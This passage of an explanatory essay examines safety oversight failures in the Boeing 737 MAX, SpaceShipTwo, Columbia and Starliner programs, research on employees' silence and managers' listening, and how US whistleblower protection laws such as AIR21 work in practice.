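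Ewbank also objected to how the FAA had certified the MAX. Because the MAX was a derivative, Boeing did not have to meet many requirements that the FAA had introduced since 1967. Boeing also won an exception from installing a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first, after arguing that this would be impractical and expensive. Experts told a panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. Ewbank called that conclusion "utterly incorrect."

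He was right that a new certificate would have made more rules apply, but it would not by itself have made Boeing disclose the 2012 simulator result. An international review of the MAX's flight controls found that when regulators concentrate on the parts a manufacturer has changed, they may miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

Approving a design cannot guarantee that the aircraft will be built properly. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, warned about how the company was building the MAX. In June 2018, the plant had 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside, and Boeing was raising production from 47 a month to 52. Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, to say that workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established processes. He recommended a temporary shutdown.

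Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first, but Pierson had to wait more than five weeks for a meeting. At the meeting, Pierson told Campbell that the military would stop work if it saw similar signs of danger. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired early that August because he thought Boeing was not taking his concerns seriously enough.

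Boeing seems to have built both crashed aircraft around the time of Pierson's warnings, but this does not show that manufacturing faults caused the crashes. On Lion Air's fatal flight, the sensor that misled MCAS was the refurbished part that the mechanic had fitted the day before, not the one that came with the aircraft from Renton.

### SpaceShipTwo and the limits of consent

Companies can carry people into space from the United States without the government certifying that the vehicle is safe for them. They need a license from the FAA, but it is mainly meant to protect people who are not on board. The law requires operators to warn paying passengers of this lack of certification in writing and obtain their written consent. Congress has restricted the FAA's power to regulate passenger safety to give the industry time to gain experience.

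SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic under an FAA experimental permit. On October 31, 2014, it broke up over California about 13 seconds after release from its carrier aircraft. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* (2015).

The craft had a "feather," a movable tail section that slowed and steadied it during its return. The copilot was supposed to unlock it at 1.4 times the speed of sound but did so too early. Aerodynamic forces then pushed the feather open, and the craft broke apart. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against the possibility that a single human error could be catastrophic.

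SpaceRef noted that the copilot was an experienced test pilot who had unlocked the feather at the right speed in numerous simulations. On the day of the accident, he was under time pressure and felt vibration and loads that he had not experienced recently. Scaled had assumed that a trained pilot would not make a particular mistake, much as Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct a software fault.

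The FAA granted Scaled's permit in May 2012 and renewed it a year later. It then reviewed the company's hazard analysis again and found that the analysis did not meet the requirements on software and human error. In July 2013, the FAA waived those requirements, although Scaled had not requested a waiver, according to Scientific American. The agency reasoned that the operation would "not jeopardize public health and safety" (Gizmodo, 2015). The waiver relied on precautions described in Scaled's application, but the FAA failed to ensure that Scaled was taking them, SpaceNews reported.

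FAA managers had also blocked some of their staff's technical questions because the questions did not directly concern public safety. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* adds that the NTSB cited pressure within the FAA to move applications along but did not specify its source.

The waiver was defensible if the FAA's only job was to protect people on the ground. Debris fell over a five-mile area and injured nobody there. But a proper analysis of human error could have protected the crew too, because someone would have had to consider what would happen if the copilot unlocked the feather early. Scaled might still have responded with more training instead of changing the design.

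Passengers could not have given informed consent to a danger that Scaled had not adequately considered. No passengers were aboard SpaceShipTwo, but if there had been, they would have learned from the required warning only that the government had not certified the vehicle. Passengers can reasonably accept a risk when someone has investigated it and described it honestly. OceanGate's customers were in a worse position, because the company had exaggerated how often the hull had dived.

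### Does certification block innovation?

Like Stockton Rush, other critics of certification argue that it favors old designs. They say developers have to satisfy rules that experts wrote for other machines, and may run out of money before anyone approves a better design. They also argue that developers know more about their technology than the regulator does, and that the government should let adults take part in an experiment if they want to.

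Boeing made the 737 MAX by updating a 1967 design, which let it avoid some of the requirements for a completely new aircraft. Rules meant to make flying safer also gave Boeing a financial reason to reject synthetic airspeed, a safety improvement, because adding it could have led to a requirement for simulator training.

This doesn't mean developers of new machines should go without outside approval. The Titan had no classification, and SpaceShipTwo had a waiver for the analysis it most needed. Without the usual requirements, important questions about both designs went unanswered. 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* quotes Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Marine Board of Investigation into the Titan, calling for stronger oversight and "clear options" for operators with new concepts.

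A regulator could provide such an option by approving a machine in stages. It might let a trained crew take a new submersible to a shallow depth, allow deeper dives once inspectors had found no damage, and allow passengers only in the final stage. The developer would then have progress to show its investors before paying for full certification. The regulator would need strain measurements, inspections and tests to destruction as well as a record of successful dives, because even after 30 in a row the failure rate could still be nearly 10% per dive.

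Staged approval also depends on the regulator's willingness to refuse permission. An experimental permit is one form of staged approval, and the FAA renewed SpaceShipTwo's permit for a second time in May 2014, after finding the hazard analysis deficient.

Testing without people aboard might have revealed the weaknesses of the Titan's hull, but testing is less reliable when safety depends on how people behave under stress. A simulator test showed that a pilot could be slow to respond to MCAS, but the simulations for SpaceShipTwo did not show that a skilled copilot might unlock the feather too early. Developers therefore have to design for mistakes that their test crews have not made.

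Independent review of the safety argument is the most promising approach for a machine that no existing rules fit. The developer explains why it thinks the machine is safe and gives evidence for each claim, and reviewers from outside the project look for gaps. With MCAS, the argument would have included the claim that pilots could respond in time. A reviewer who had seen the 2012 simulator result would have had good reason to reject that claim.

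Reviewers can do this only if the developer has to disclose unfavorable results. The House Transportation Committee argued for requiring such disclosure after finding that Boeing had kept the simulator result to itself. Reviewers also need expertise and the authority to delay the project. When the FAA reviewed SpaceShipTwo, it found that the required analysis was missing but then waived the requirement.

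These precautions cost money, though an accident can cost far more. Boeing stood to lose up to about $400 million under its contract with Southwest if the FAA required simulator training. By January 2020, it estimated the cost of the two crashes at $19 billion. A small company might not survive either expense, so regulators who want to encourage new designs should make the early stages of review quick and cheap, and allow passengers only in the later ones.

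## Why do staff stay silent, and why are those who speak not heard?

Independent reviewers can assess only the dangers they hear about. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Boeing told the FAA about the slow response to MCAS in a simulator. This silence was a failure of safety voice. Ed Pierson did speak up about the 737 factory, but he retired believing Boeing had not taken him seriously, which was a failure of safety listening.

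An employer that confuses staff silence with managers' failure to listen will choose the wrong remedy. If staff are hiding what they know, the employer has to make speaking up safer and more worthwhile. But encouraging staff who already speak up only produces more warnings that the same managers ignore.

### Why people keep quiet

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that a whole organization can fall silent, not just its timid members. Managers who dislike bad news, or who assume that they know best, tend to react badly to criticism. Their staff compare experiences and come to share the belief that raising a problem is dangerous and will change nothing.

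The paper offered a theory without data. Milliken, Morrison and a colleague later interviewed 40 employees, most of whom could remember hiding a concern from a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. People who volunteer for such interviews may not be typical, and few of their concerns involved physical danger.

Fear of punishment and a belief that reporting is futile can each keep staff silent without the other. A company that never punishes anyone can still teach its staff to keep quiet by repeatedly losing their reports. Uncertainty also silences people, especially around a new machine, because nobody yet knows which odd readings are normal. An engineer who sees one may reasonably suppose that someone with more data has already explained it. Junior employees may also defer to rank without being afraid, because they think the decision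 belongs to the boss.

Amy Edmondson of Harvard studied psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can admit mistakes or question each other without suffering for it. Her 1999 study covered 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did so performed better. Confidence in the team's abilities did not predict these behaviors once she controlled for psychological safety. The study shows only an association, at one company where mistakes were rarely fatal.

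In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson found the better-led units recorded more medication errors. She suspected their staff were more willing to report errors. If so, error counts can mislead in the same way as workplace injury records.

### What people do when they see a hazard

Surveys and interviews depend on what people remember or think they would do. Mark Noort's doctoral thesis, *The behavioural nature of safety voice*, includes twelve experiments with 1,222 participants. To see who would object, Noort and his colleagues Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie developed a test in which participants faced an apparent hazard, a person about to walk across a weak wooden plank.

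In the first three of these studies, with 273 participants, people's accounts of their own behavior often did not match what they had done. Changing how dangerous the plank seemed changed how people spoke up. The researchers distinguished people who stayed silent despite being worried from those who stayed silent because nothing worried them. Only the worried ones are withholding a warning, but an accident report would not distinguish the two groups. However, the participants had no career at stake and no boss who wanted the walk to go ahead.

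*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzes cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. It codes 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers, noting each time someone raised a hazard and how others responded within the next three turns.

Someone raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. In 82 of them, nearly half, every response was favorable. In 33, about a fifth, crew members repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns. Most of these accidents therefore do not fit the familiar account of a first officer who stays silent, and many do not fit that of a captain who won't listen. Some warnings came too late. On one Scandinavian airliner, the crew recognized that the engines were failing but could do nothing about the ice the engines had already ingested.

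The threshold for speaking up was low, though. Remarks by captains counted as well as those by their juniors, and a first officer who mentioned the weather but not the captain's mistake could still count as having spoken up. Some remarks were barely warnings. Before a TWA crash, the first officer complained that he hated "the altitude jumping around" and that watching it gave him a headache. The captain, who was looking for the ground, did not respond.

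Noort and colleagues also found that crews raised fewer hazards when others listened poorly, although this explained only about 4% of the variation. Junior crew members got less favorable responses than captains. Junior members were also less likely to raise hazards at airlines from countries where people more readily accept inequalities of rank. A 50-point rise on an index of this acceptance, about half its range, cut the odds by roughly a third.

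The transcripts cannot show how often speaking up prevents a crash, because the study included no normal flights or close calls. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a broader study of 412 incidents, found that better listening was associated with less severe outcomes, apparently because it helped teams recover an accurate picture of what was happening.

### Columbia: three requests for a picture

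The space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. After 81 seconds, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing at more than 500 miles per hour. Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of it. One was out of focus because NASA had not maintained its lens properly.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, tried to work out the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, NASA's procedures should have given the team formal status and put shuttle managers in charge of it. Neither happened, which left the team in what the board called "organizational limbo," with a deadline but little other guidance.

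The team used a program called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted that the foam would have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage from small pieces. They gave less attention to the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. A separate formula, based on ice, predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit at 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice.

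The engineers knew how uncertain this was and wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing.

| Who wanted images | How the request traveled | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch film analysts, January 17 | Bob Page, who led the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, who later contacted the military | Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had the approach to the military withdrawn on January 22 |
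| Contractor staff on the Debris Assessment Team, January 21 | Their manager called Lambert Austin at NASA, who phoned the military's shuttle support office and said he was only gathering information | The same withdrawal |
| The whole Debris Assessment Team, January 21 | Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, emailed his managers in the engineering department | He heard back that the shuttle program did not want outside images |

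Before withdrawing the request, Ham asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and none of them did. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that it wanted images. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that a senior official at NASA headquarters had also turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help.

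CBS News reported that on January 22, Rocha drafted an email calling it wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" not to ask for outside pictures. He cited the NASA posters telling staff "If it's not safe, say so," and added that the matter was "that serious," according to *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003). He never sent the email, and told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and had deferred to management's judgment.

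Rocha's case involved both silence and poor listening. He spoke up more than once, but his managers did not act, and he then kept his strongest warning to himself. That same week he also went through a colleague, who approached a flight director, and learned that managers considered the matter "a dead issue."

On January 24, the Debris Assessment Team reported that it saw no threat to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The foam had breached a leading-edge panel, and hot gas entered the wing.

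### How the warning lost its force

In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, a set of slides for NASA colleagues, Rocha (2011) recalls a pervasive attitude of "Prove it's unsafe first!" Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand before Challenger, but Columbia's engineers were in a harder position because they needed images to show that the wing was dangerously damaged, and managers would not order images unless someone showed that they were necessary. Rocha had warned in his request that without images, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible," with no way to narrow them down.

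Nobody had proved that the wing was safe. On January 21, before the team had finished its analysis, Ham told a meeting that there was "not much we can do about it," though nobody had studied possible remedies. She then turned to whether NASA's reasons for flying after earlier foam losses had been sound. In an email that day she called one of those justifications "lousy." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that rejecting it could have delayed the next launch, which Ham was due to help manage. The board later concluded that sending another shuttle to rescue the crew would have been difficult but possible, if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

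People also left out doubts as they passed information up to managers. The managers heard that the foam resembled a piece that had come loose two flights earlier, but nobody at that level examined the difference between that piece hitting a booster rocket and this one hitting the wing. They relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer who thought any damage would only need maintenance after landing. He was an expert on tiles, not on the carbon panels. Rocha concedes that the Debris Assessment Team's final presentation also did not emphasize how uncertain its analysis was. He quotes a colleague who said of the job of passing information around, "I integrate information down, not upward."

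His slides also mention a "Rocha filter", meaning that people expected him to overstate problems and discounted what he said. This can be rational, since a warning from an engineer who predicts disaster every month is weaker evidence than a first warning from someone who rarely complains. But managers who discount the person may never look at the evidence, and in this case the whole team had agreed to ask for images. Rocha later advised engineers to bring a group of knowledgeable colleagues with them, so that nobody could dismiss a lone messenger. He was an interested party writing eight years later, but the emails from the flight support much of his account.

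The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. It criticized the agency for relying on past success instead of finding out why foam kept coming off, and for letting an informal chain of command replace its rules. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day but met five times during the 16-day flight. The board also found that safety staff had often accepted serious risks without adequate analysis and had said little during the flight, although NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble.

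In its report, quoted by Spaceflight Now, the board insisted that people remain responsible for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems by replacing them.

### Starliner: many meetings, little trust

After Columbia, NASA gave engineers more ways to object, including an appeal to the head of the agency. Rocha warned in 2011 that the improvement was fading and that engineers were gradually being expected to prove danger again. NASA faced a test of its new habits in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore to the International Space Station and five thrusters failed on approach. The crew docked after recovering four of them, and NASA spent the summer deciding whether to bring the astronauts home in the same capsule.

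NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said at the time that he was "hyper-focused" on combating organizational silence, according to The Space Review. That August, NASA decided to return Starliner empty. Williams and Wilmore came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March, after about nine months on a mission planned for about a week.

NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the 312-page report a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the report in detail. The organizational section drew on 66 interviews with staff ranging from line engineers to senior managers. The investigators described crew safety as the main subject of discussion throughout the mission, although Scientific American reported that some staff thought it was less central than it might have been. Many interviewees were scathing about the discussions themselves.

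Some said Boeing should have had to show that the spacecraft was safe, but NASA seemed to have to show that it was unsafe. They felt confident people at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program presented the data too optimistically, as if they were lobbying. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill." Several described yelling. The journalist Joey Roulette quotes another official as saying there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between the teams.

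Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return. Technical teams complained that this left too little time to analyze the data. Staff from outside Boeing and the commercial crew program felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American.

The investigators traced these problems to decisions made long before the flight. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract, so it knew too little about the vehicle. It also wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, which made it more willing to accept risk. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA launched the crew without establishing why. The report called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant" (Michigan Public, 2026). Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the flight, said many witnesses believed the program's managers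 could succeed only if Starliner launched.

Columbia's managers met too seldom and refused an inexpensive source of evidence, while Starliner's met constantly and spent weeks collecting data. In both cases, staff did not know whose decision it was, and objectors felt that they carried the burden of proof. The objections to flying the crew home on Starliner did have time to reach senior officials, who chose the cautious option. By then, NASA was better at letting staff raise concerns than at making it bearable to do so.

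The report is limited as evidence because it relies heavily on recollections of angry meetings, and people who lost an argument may remember it as unfair. Isaacman also had less reason than his predecessor to defend the decisions. Boeing said it had since made "significant cultural changes" in line with the findings. Some yelling may be unavoidable if people are to have a real disagreement before a decision instead of after an accident. The complaints about missing agendas and unclear authority are more serious, because those problems made it harder to use what people said.

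### False alarms and hindsight

Managers hear many warnings, and most prove unfounded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a space program's managers receive 500 serious warnings in ten years, of which five concern something that would destroy a vehicle. A good review that catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones would flag about 54 warnings, roughly 49 of them false. A manager who dismissed all 500 would be right 99% of the time but would lose five vehicles.

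After an accident, the one correct warning is easy to find. Investigators look for emails that mention the part that failed, and they have no reason to look for emails from staff who were just as worried about parts that held. Before Columbia's last flight, engineers were also dealing with cracks in the fuel lines and doubtful material in a booster attachment ring. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and they had all landed.

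Even the people who worried about Columbia were only partly right. In the flight's final week, Rocha and a landing gear specialist feared that an overheated tire might explode, which is not how the shuttle was lost. Their team had formally reported no threat to the flight, so a manager could fairly say that the experts had cleared the shuttle to land. But the team had reached that conclusion without the pictures it had asked for. By refusing that request, managers had helped produce the reassurance they relied on.

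It is also uncertain what the pictures would have shown. Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, told senators that even the best spy satellites might not have detected the damage, according to CBS News. The pictures were still worth requesting despite that uncertainty. If a warning has a 1% chance of being right, and checking it has a 50% chance of leading to a rescue, the check is worth 0.5% of what the accident would cost. For a $2 billion loss, that is $10 million, before counting the crew. Grounding the fleet for every such warning would be absurd, but a photograph costs far less.

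Managers can therefore require little evidence to investigate a warning and more to halt the operation. This works less well when the only safe response is expensive. Thiokol's engineers had a few hours before the Challenger launch and no quick test that could have settled the argument, so their managers had to choose between delaying the launch and risking it.

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a manager chose well. Starliner made it back to Earth without its crew, but one of the crew module's thrusters failed on the way down. According to the investigators, losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard. Someone who knew only that the capsule made it back might call the objections a false alarm.

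## What happens to people who report, and what does the law do for them?

OceanGate dismissed David Lochridge days after he reported defects in the Titan's first hull, and Thiokol sidelined Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald after they testified about Challenger. These cases are famous because of the disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often employers punish staff who report a problem. Survey estimates range from about one in five to four in five.

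### How common is retaliation?

Some of the best data on retaliation come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees and has surveyed them several times since 1980. The management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli used its data to argue that retaliation is far from universal. About 42,000 people answered the 2010 survey. Of those who thought others knew they had reported wrongdoing, roughly a third said they had faced reprisals or threats.

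For private companies, the reported rate of retaliation depends heavily on the survey. In 2013 the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit research group, surveyed about 6,400 US workers, and about a fifth of those who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation. The group, since renamed the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, put the US rate at 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. It had switched to a new international survey in the meantime, so the figures are hard to compare, and the actual rate is unlikely to have quadrupled in seven years.

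The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe reported in 1999 that about two thirds of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or retired under pressure. Similar shares described blacklisting, bad performance reviews, closer monitoring and being shunned by colleagues. But the researchers found many of these people through advocacy groups, which workers tend to contact after an employer has retaliated against them.

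Rates also vary because respondents disagree on whether being snubbed counts as retaliation, and because they have to guess at their managers' motives. Someone who misses a promotion may wrongly blame a report they made the year before, and someone whose boss quietly blocks a transfer may never find out.

Most people report inside the organization first. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, fewer than one in five of those who reported misconduct told an outsider, and about one in 50 went outside without also telling their employer. A law that protected only reports to the government would leave most of the people at risk unprotected.

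### How an anti-retaliation law works

The United States has no general law against retaliation by private employers. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and hazards, and OSHA enforces 25 of them, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *National Whistleblower Day Highlights Worker Protections Against Retaliation* (2026). The aviation law, AIR21, is fairly typical, and its text is in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*.

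Suppose an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer emails her manager that a part breaks an FAA standard, and the company fires her a month later. Her email is a protected disclosure if AIR21 covers her, what she reported and whom she told. The law covers people who work for airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers. It protects information they give their employer or the federal government about an alleged violation of FAA rules or other federal aviation safety law. If she reasonably believed that the part broke the rules, she is protected even if it turns out to comply.

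She must also have suffered an adverse action, such as dismissal or worse treatment over pay or working conditions. She has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, where OSHA investigates. In 2018, a Labor Department judge dismissed a complaint against a FedEx company because the worker had filed too late.

The engineer must then meet the contributing-factor test by showing that her email played some part in her dismissal. Evidence that her manager complained about the email while planning to fire her may be enough, even if she had also missed deadlines. The company can still win if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. That is a higher standard than hers, which is to show that her account is more likely than not.

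OSHA has 60 days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe her. If it finds for her, it orders the company to reinstate her with back pay and to compensate her for other losses. Either side can then ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge, appeal to the department's review board (Federal Register, 2003), and finally appeal to a federal appeals court.

The company is supposed to take the whistleblower back while the case continues, but AIR21's enforcement clauses mention only final orders. Advocates cited by Whistleblower Network News complain of a loophole in how early reinstatement orders are enforced.

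The nuclear industry has a similar law, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. It uses the same contributing-factor test and gives employers the same defense, but OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act* shows that the law is more favorable to workers in several ways.

| | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (section 211) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 90 days | 180 days |
| Refusing to do illegal work | Not listed | Protected, if the worker has told the employer why it is illegal |
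| Time OSHA has to investigate | 60 days | 30 days |
| Starting again in a federal trial court | Not available | Available after a year without a final decision |
| Effect on the safety problem | The Labor Department notifies the FAA | Regulators may not delay dealing with a serious hazard because of the complaint |

Access to a trial court matters most when the agency is slow. A federal judge ruled in 2018, in a case against Boeing, that workers cannot bring AIR21 claims in trial court, so an aviation worker whose investigation stalls has to wait. The last difference matters for public safety. Under section 211, regulators may not treat a finding of no retaliation as evidence that the plant is safe, since a worker who loses an employment dispute may still be right about the hazard.

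### Does the employer have to mean harm?

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS fired him soon afterward. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial law that borrows AIR21's burdens of proof, and a jury ruled in his favor. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

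In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. A worker has to prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that anyone felt hostile. This matters in safety disputes because a manager may remove a persistent objector in the sincere belief that the team will work better. Under the Court's reading, the manager has still retaliated if the objections were part of the reason.

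Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a separate opinion, quoted by Ogletree Deakins, that workers still need some proof of intent, meaning proof that the report was a reason for the decision. Neal, Fink and Vest (2024), in *No Retaliatory Intent Required?*, told employers that the ruling contained nothing new. That was largely true where appeals courts had already refused to require proof of hostility, but elsewhere the ruling removed a serious obstacle for workers.

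After Murray won in the Supreme Court, the appeals court threw out the verdict again in February 2025, this time because the trial judge had described "contributing factor" too loosely.

### John Barnett's complaint against Boeing

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years. In November 2010 he became a quality manager at its new plant in North Charleston, South Carolina, which assembled the 787. In *First Amended Complaint*, Barnett (2024) alleges that managers there pressed him not to document defects, and that when he persisted they marked down his performance, took him off investigations and blocked his transfers. This is his lawyers' account, which no judge tested at a hearing.

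By his account, he complained internally for years, starting with emails to a director in 2012 and continuing with ethics complaints in 2014 and 2016. He filed a complaint under AIR21 on January 16, 2017, and left Boeing that March.

The 90-day deadline covered only conduct since October 18, 2016, but some of the treatment he complained of dated from 2014. His lawyers argued that Boeing's conduct formed one continuing hostile environment, which courts can treat as a single violation. They also argued that Boeing's conduct had forced him to retire, which the law can treat as a dismissal.

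Barnett's performance reviews show how hard retaliation can be to identify. One from 2014 criticized him for using email "to express process violations" instead of raising them face to face. Barnett understood this as an instruction to leave no record. *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide* (Tully, 2024) describes evidence from Boeing's lawyers that supports a different reading. A manager wrote that Barnett should learn to work in gray areas "while maintaining compliance," and another email described him as technically one of the best but lacking people skills. A review can be both a fair comment on someone's manner and a punishment for what he said, and the contributing-factor test exists partly for such cases.

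Barnett was at least partly right about the aircraft, though this does not prove that his managers retaliated. He had warned that metal slivers were falling onto wiring beneath the passenger floor, and FAA audits found slivers in all 10 aircraft they covered. Boeing said it had investigated and found no threat to safety, but it changed its process to keep slivers out of new aircraft. Barnett also said that a quarter of the emergency oxygen cylinders he had tested did not work. Boeing later acknowledged that some were faulty and fixed the problem.

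OSHA's 60-day deadline in Barnett's case should have fallen in March 2017. According to Boeing, OSHA concluded in 2020 that the company had not violated his whistleblower protections. The case then went to a Labor Department judge, who refused to dismiss it, ruling only that Barnett's allegations, if true, would amount to a hostile work environment.

Lawyers questioned Barnett on March 7 and 8, 2024. He agreed to continue the next day, saying he had "been waiting for seven years." He died before that session, and the coroner ruled his death a suicide. His family sued Boeing in March 2025, arguing that the company's conduct had caused the conditions that led to his death, according to NPR's *Whistleblower John Barnett’s family files wrongful death suit against Boeing*. NPR also noted that Dave Calhoun, Boeing's chief executive at the time, had told Congress in 2024 that the company had fired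 employees for retaliating against whistleblowers. His statement confirms that retaliation happened at Boeing but doesn't establish whether Barnett experienced it.

In September 2025, the two sides asked a federal judge to approve a settlement. Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000 for the wrongful death claim, including $20,000 for legal costs, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Settles Whistleblower Suit Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). A wider, confidential agreement would also end the retaliation case. Boeing denied responsibility for Barnett's death. More than eight and a half years after he filed his complaint, the only official finding on whether Boeing had retaliated was OSHA's, which favored the company.

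### How complaints usually end

OSHA completed 3,649 whistleblower cases in fiscal year 2023. About three quarters fell under the general workplace safety law, 66 under AIR21 and 16 under section 211. In May 2026, 2023 was still the latest year on OSHA's statistics page.

Most complaints fail. In fiscal 2014, OSHA dismissed 51% of the cases it decided, workers withdrew 22%, and workers and employers settled 13%, according to Safety News Alert. OSHA must have formally upheld fewer than the remaining 14% or so, because that group also includes cases that workers took to court and other kinds of settlement.

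These figures are old, and they do not show how many of the workers had suffered retaliation. OSHA has to dismiss a complaint that arrives late or concerns something the law does not cover, however badly the employer behaved. Employers also have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves weaker ones for OSHA to decide. But some employees who are about to lose their jobs for good reason file complaints in the hope of protection.

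Workers who take their cases to a judge often settle. The Labor Department's list of AIR21 cases on its judges' dockets for 2016 through 2018 has 101 entries, and 50 of them settled without a decision. Sixteen of those settlements involved Southwest Airlines, so the usual share may be lower. Judges clearly granted relief in three cases, and the parties later settled two of them. The titles of a few other decisions do not show who won.

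A settlement can be the best result for a worker who needs money and a clean reference, but it is less useful to the public. Judges sealed many of these agreements, and a settled case produces no finding about how the employer treats people who report hazards.

Delay also favors the employer, which can usually afford to wait longer than someone without a salary. Advocates blame the delay on a shortage of investigators. According to JD Supra, a budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about 67% of the current number, to handle only claims under the general safety law. That implies a current staff of roughly 113. Moving the other investigators to another office along with their cases would not necessarily slow those cases, but it would not add investigators.

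### Who and what the law leaves out

Most of these laws protect reports of violations, but something can be dangerous without violating any rule. Boeing said no rule required it to tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow response to MCAS. An employee who disclosed that slow response would have needed to connect it to some other rule to be sure of protection. This gap is widest for new kinds of machines because few rules cover them.

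Legal protection may also depend on where workers are and whom they tell. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, its review board has ruled that AIR21 does not apply outside the United States. The law protects workers who give information to their employer or the federal government, but it does not mention journalists. An engineer who goes to the press after both have ignored them takes a much greater risk.

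Confidentiality contracts discourage reports even when a court would not enforce them. OceanGate accused Lochridge of breaching a nondisclosure agreement, and he dropped his complaint. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a worker promises not to criticize the employer, can have the same effect, especially if severance pay depends on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting possible violations to it, but many safety regulators have no equivalent rule.

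Employers can also present retaliation as concern about a worker's performance, reliability or health. Karlene Petitt, a pilot at Delta Air Lines, gave managers a report on safety problems in 2016. Delta sent her for a psychiatric examination, and its doctor diagnosed bipolar disorder, a diagnosis other doctors rejected. A Labor Department judge ruled for her in December 2020, and she and Delta settled in October 2022. Such retaliation is hard to ban outright because an airline must be able to ground a pilot who is unwell. The employer's burden of proof helps, because the company has to show that it would have sent the pilot to the same doctor even if she had not filed a report.

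### What employers can reasonably ask

Employers have good reasons to limit what staff disclose. A rival could copy a design from a leaked test report, and a saboteur could use a description of a nuclear plant's security. For trade secrets, federal law protects people who disclose them in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Competitors still won't learn the secret from the report if the agency can keep it confidential.

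Employers must also be able to dismiss people. An engineer who reports a hazard may be wrong about it, careless in other work or abusive to colleagues, and a report should not guarantee permanent employment. UBS and its supporters told the Supreme Court that without a test of intent, innocent employers would lose cases over legitimate decisions. The Court answered that an employer can defend itself by showing that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical worker who had made no report.

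That answer is fair to a company with good records, but less so to a small firm that dismissed someone for real but undocumented failings. Under AIR21, an employer can recover at most $1,000 in legal fees if a complaint is frivolous or in bad faith. A larger penalty would deter some abuse, but it would also frighten the workers the law most needs to encourage, those who are honest but unsure of their evidence.

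### Paying people to report

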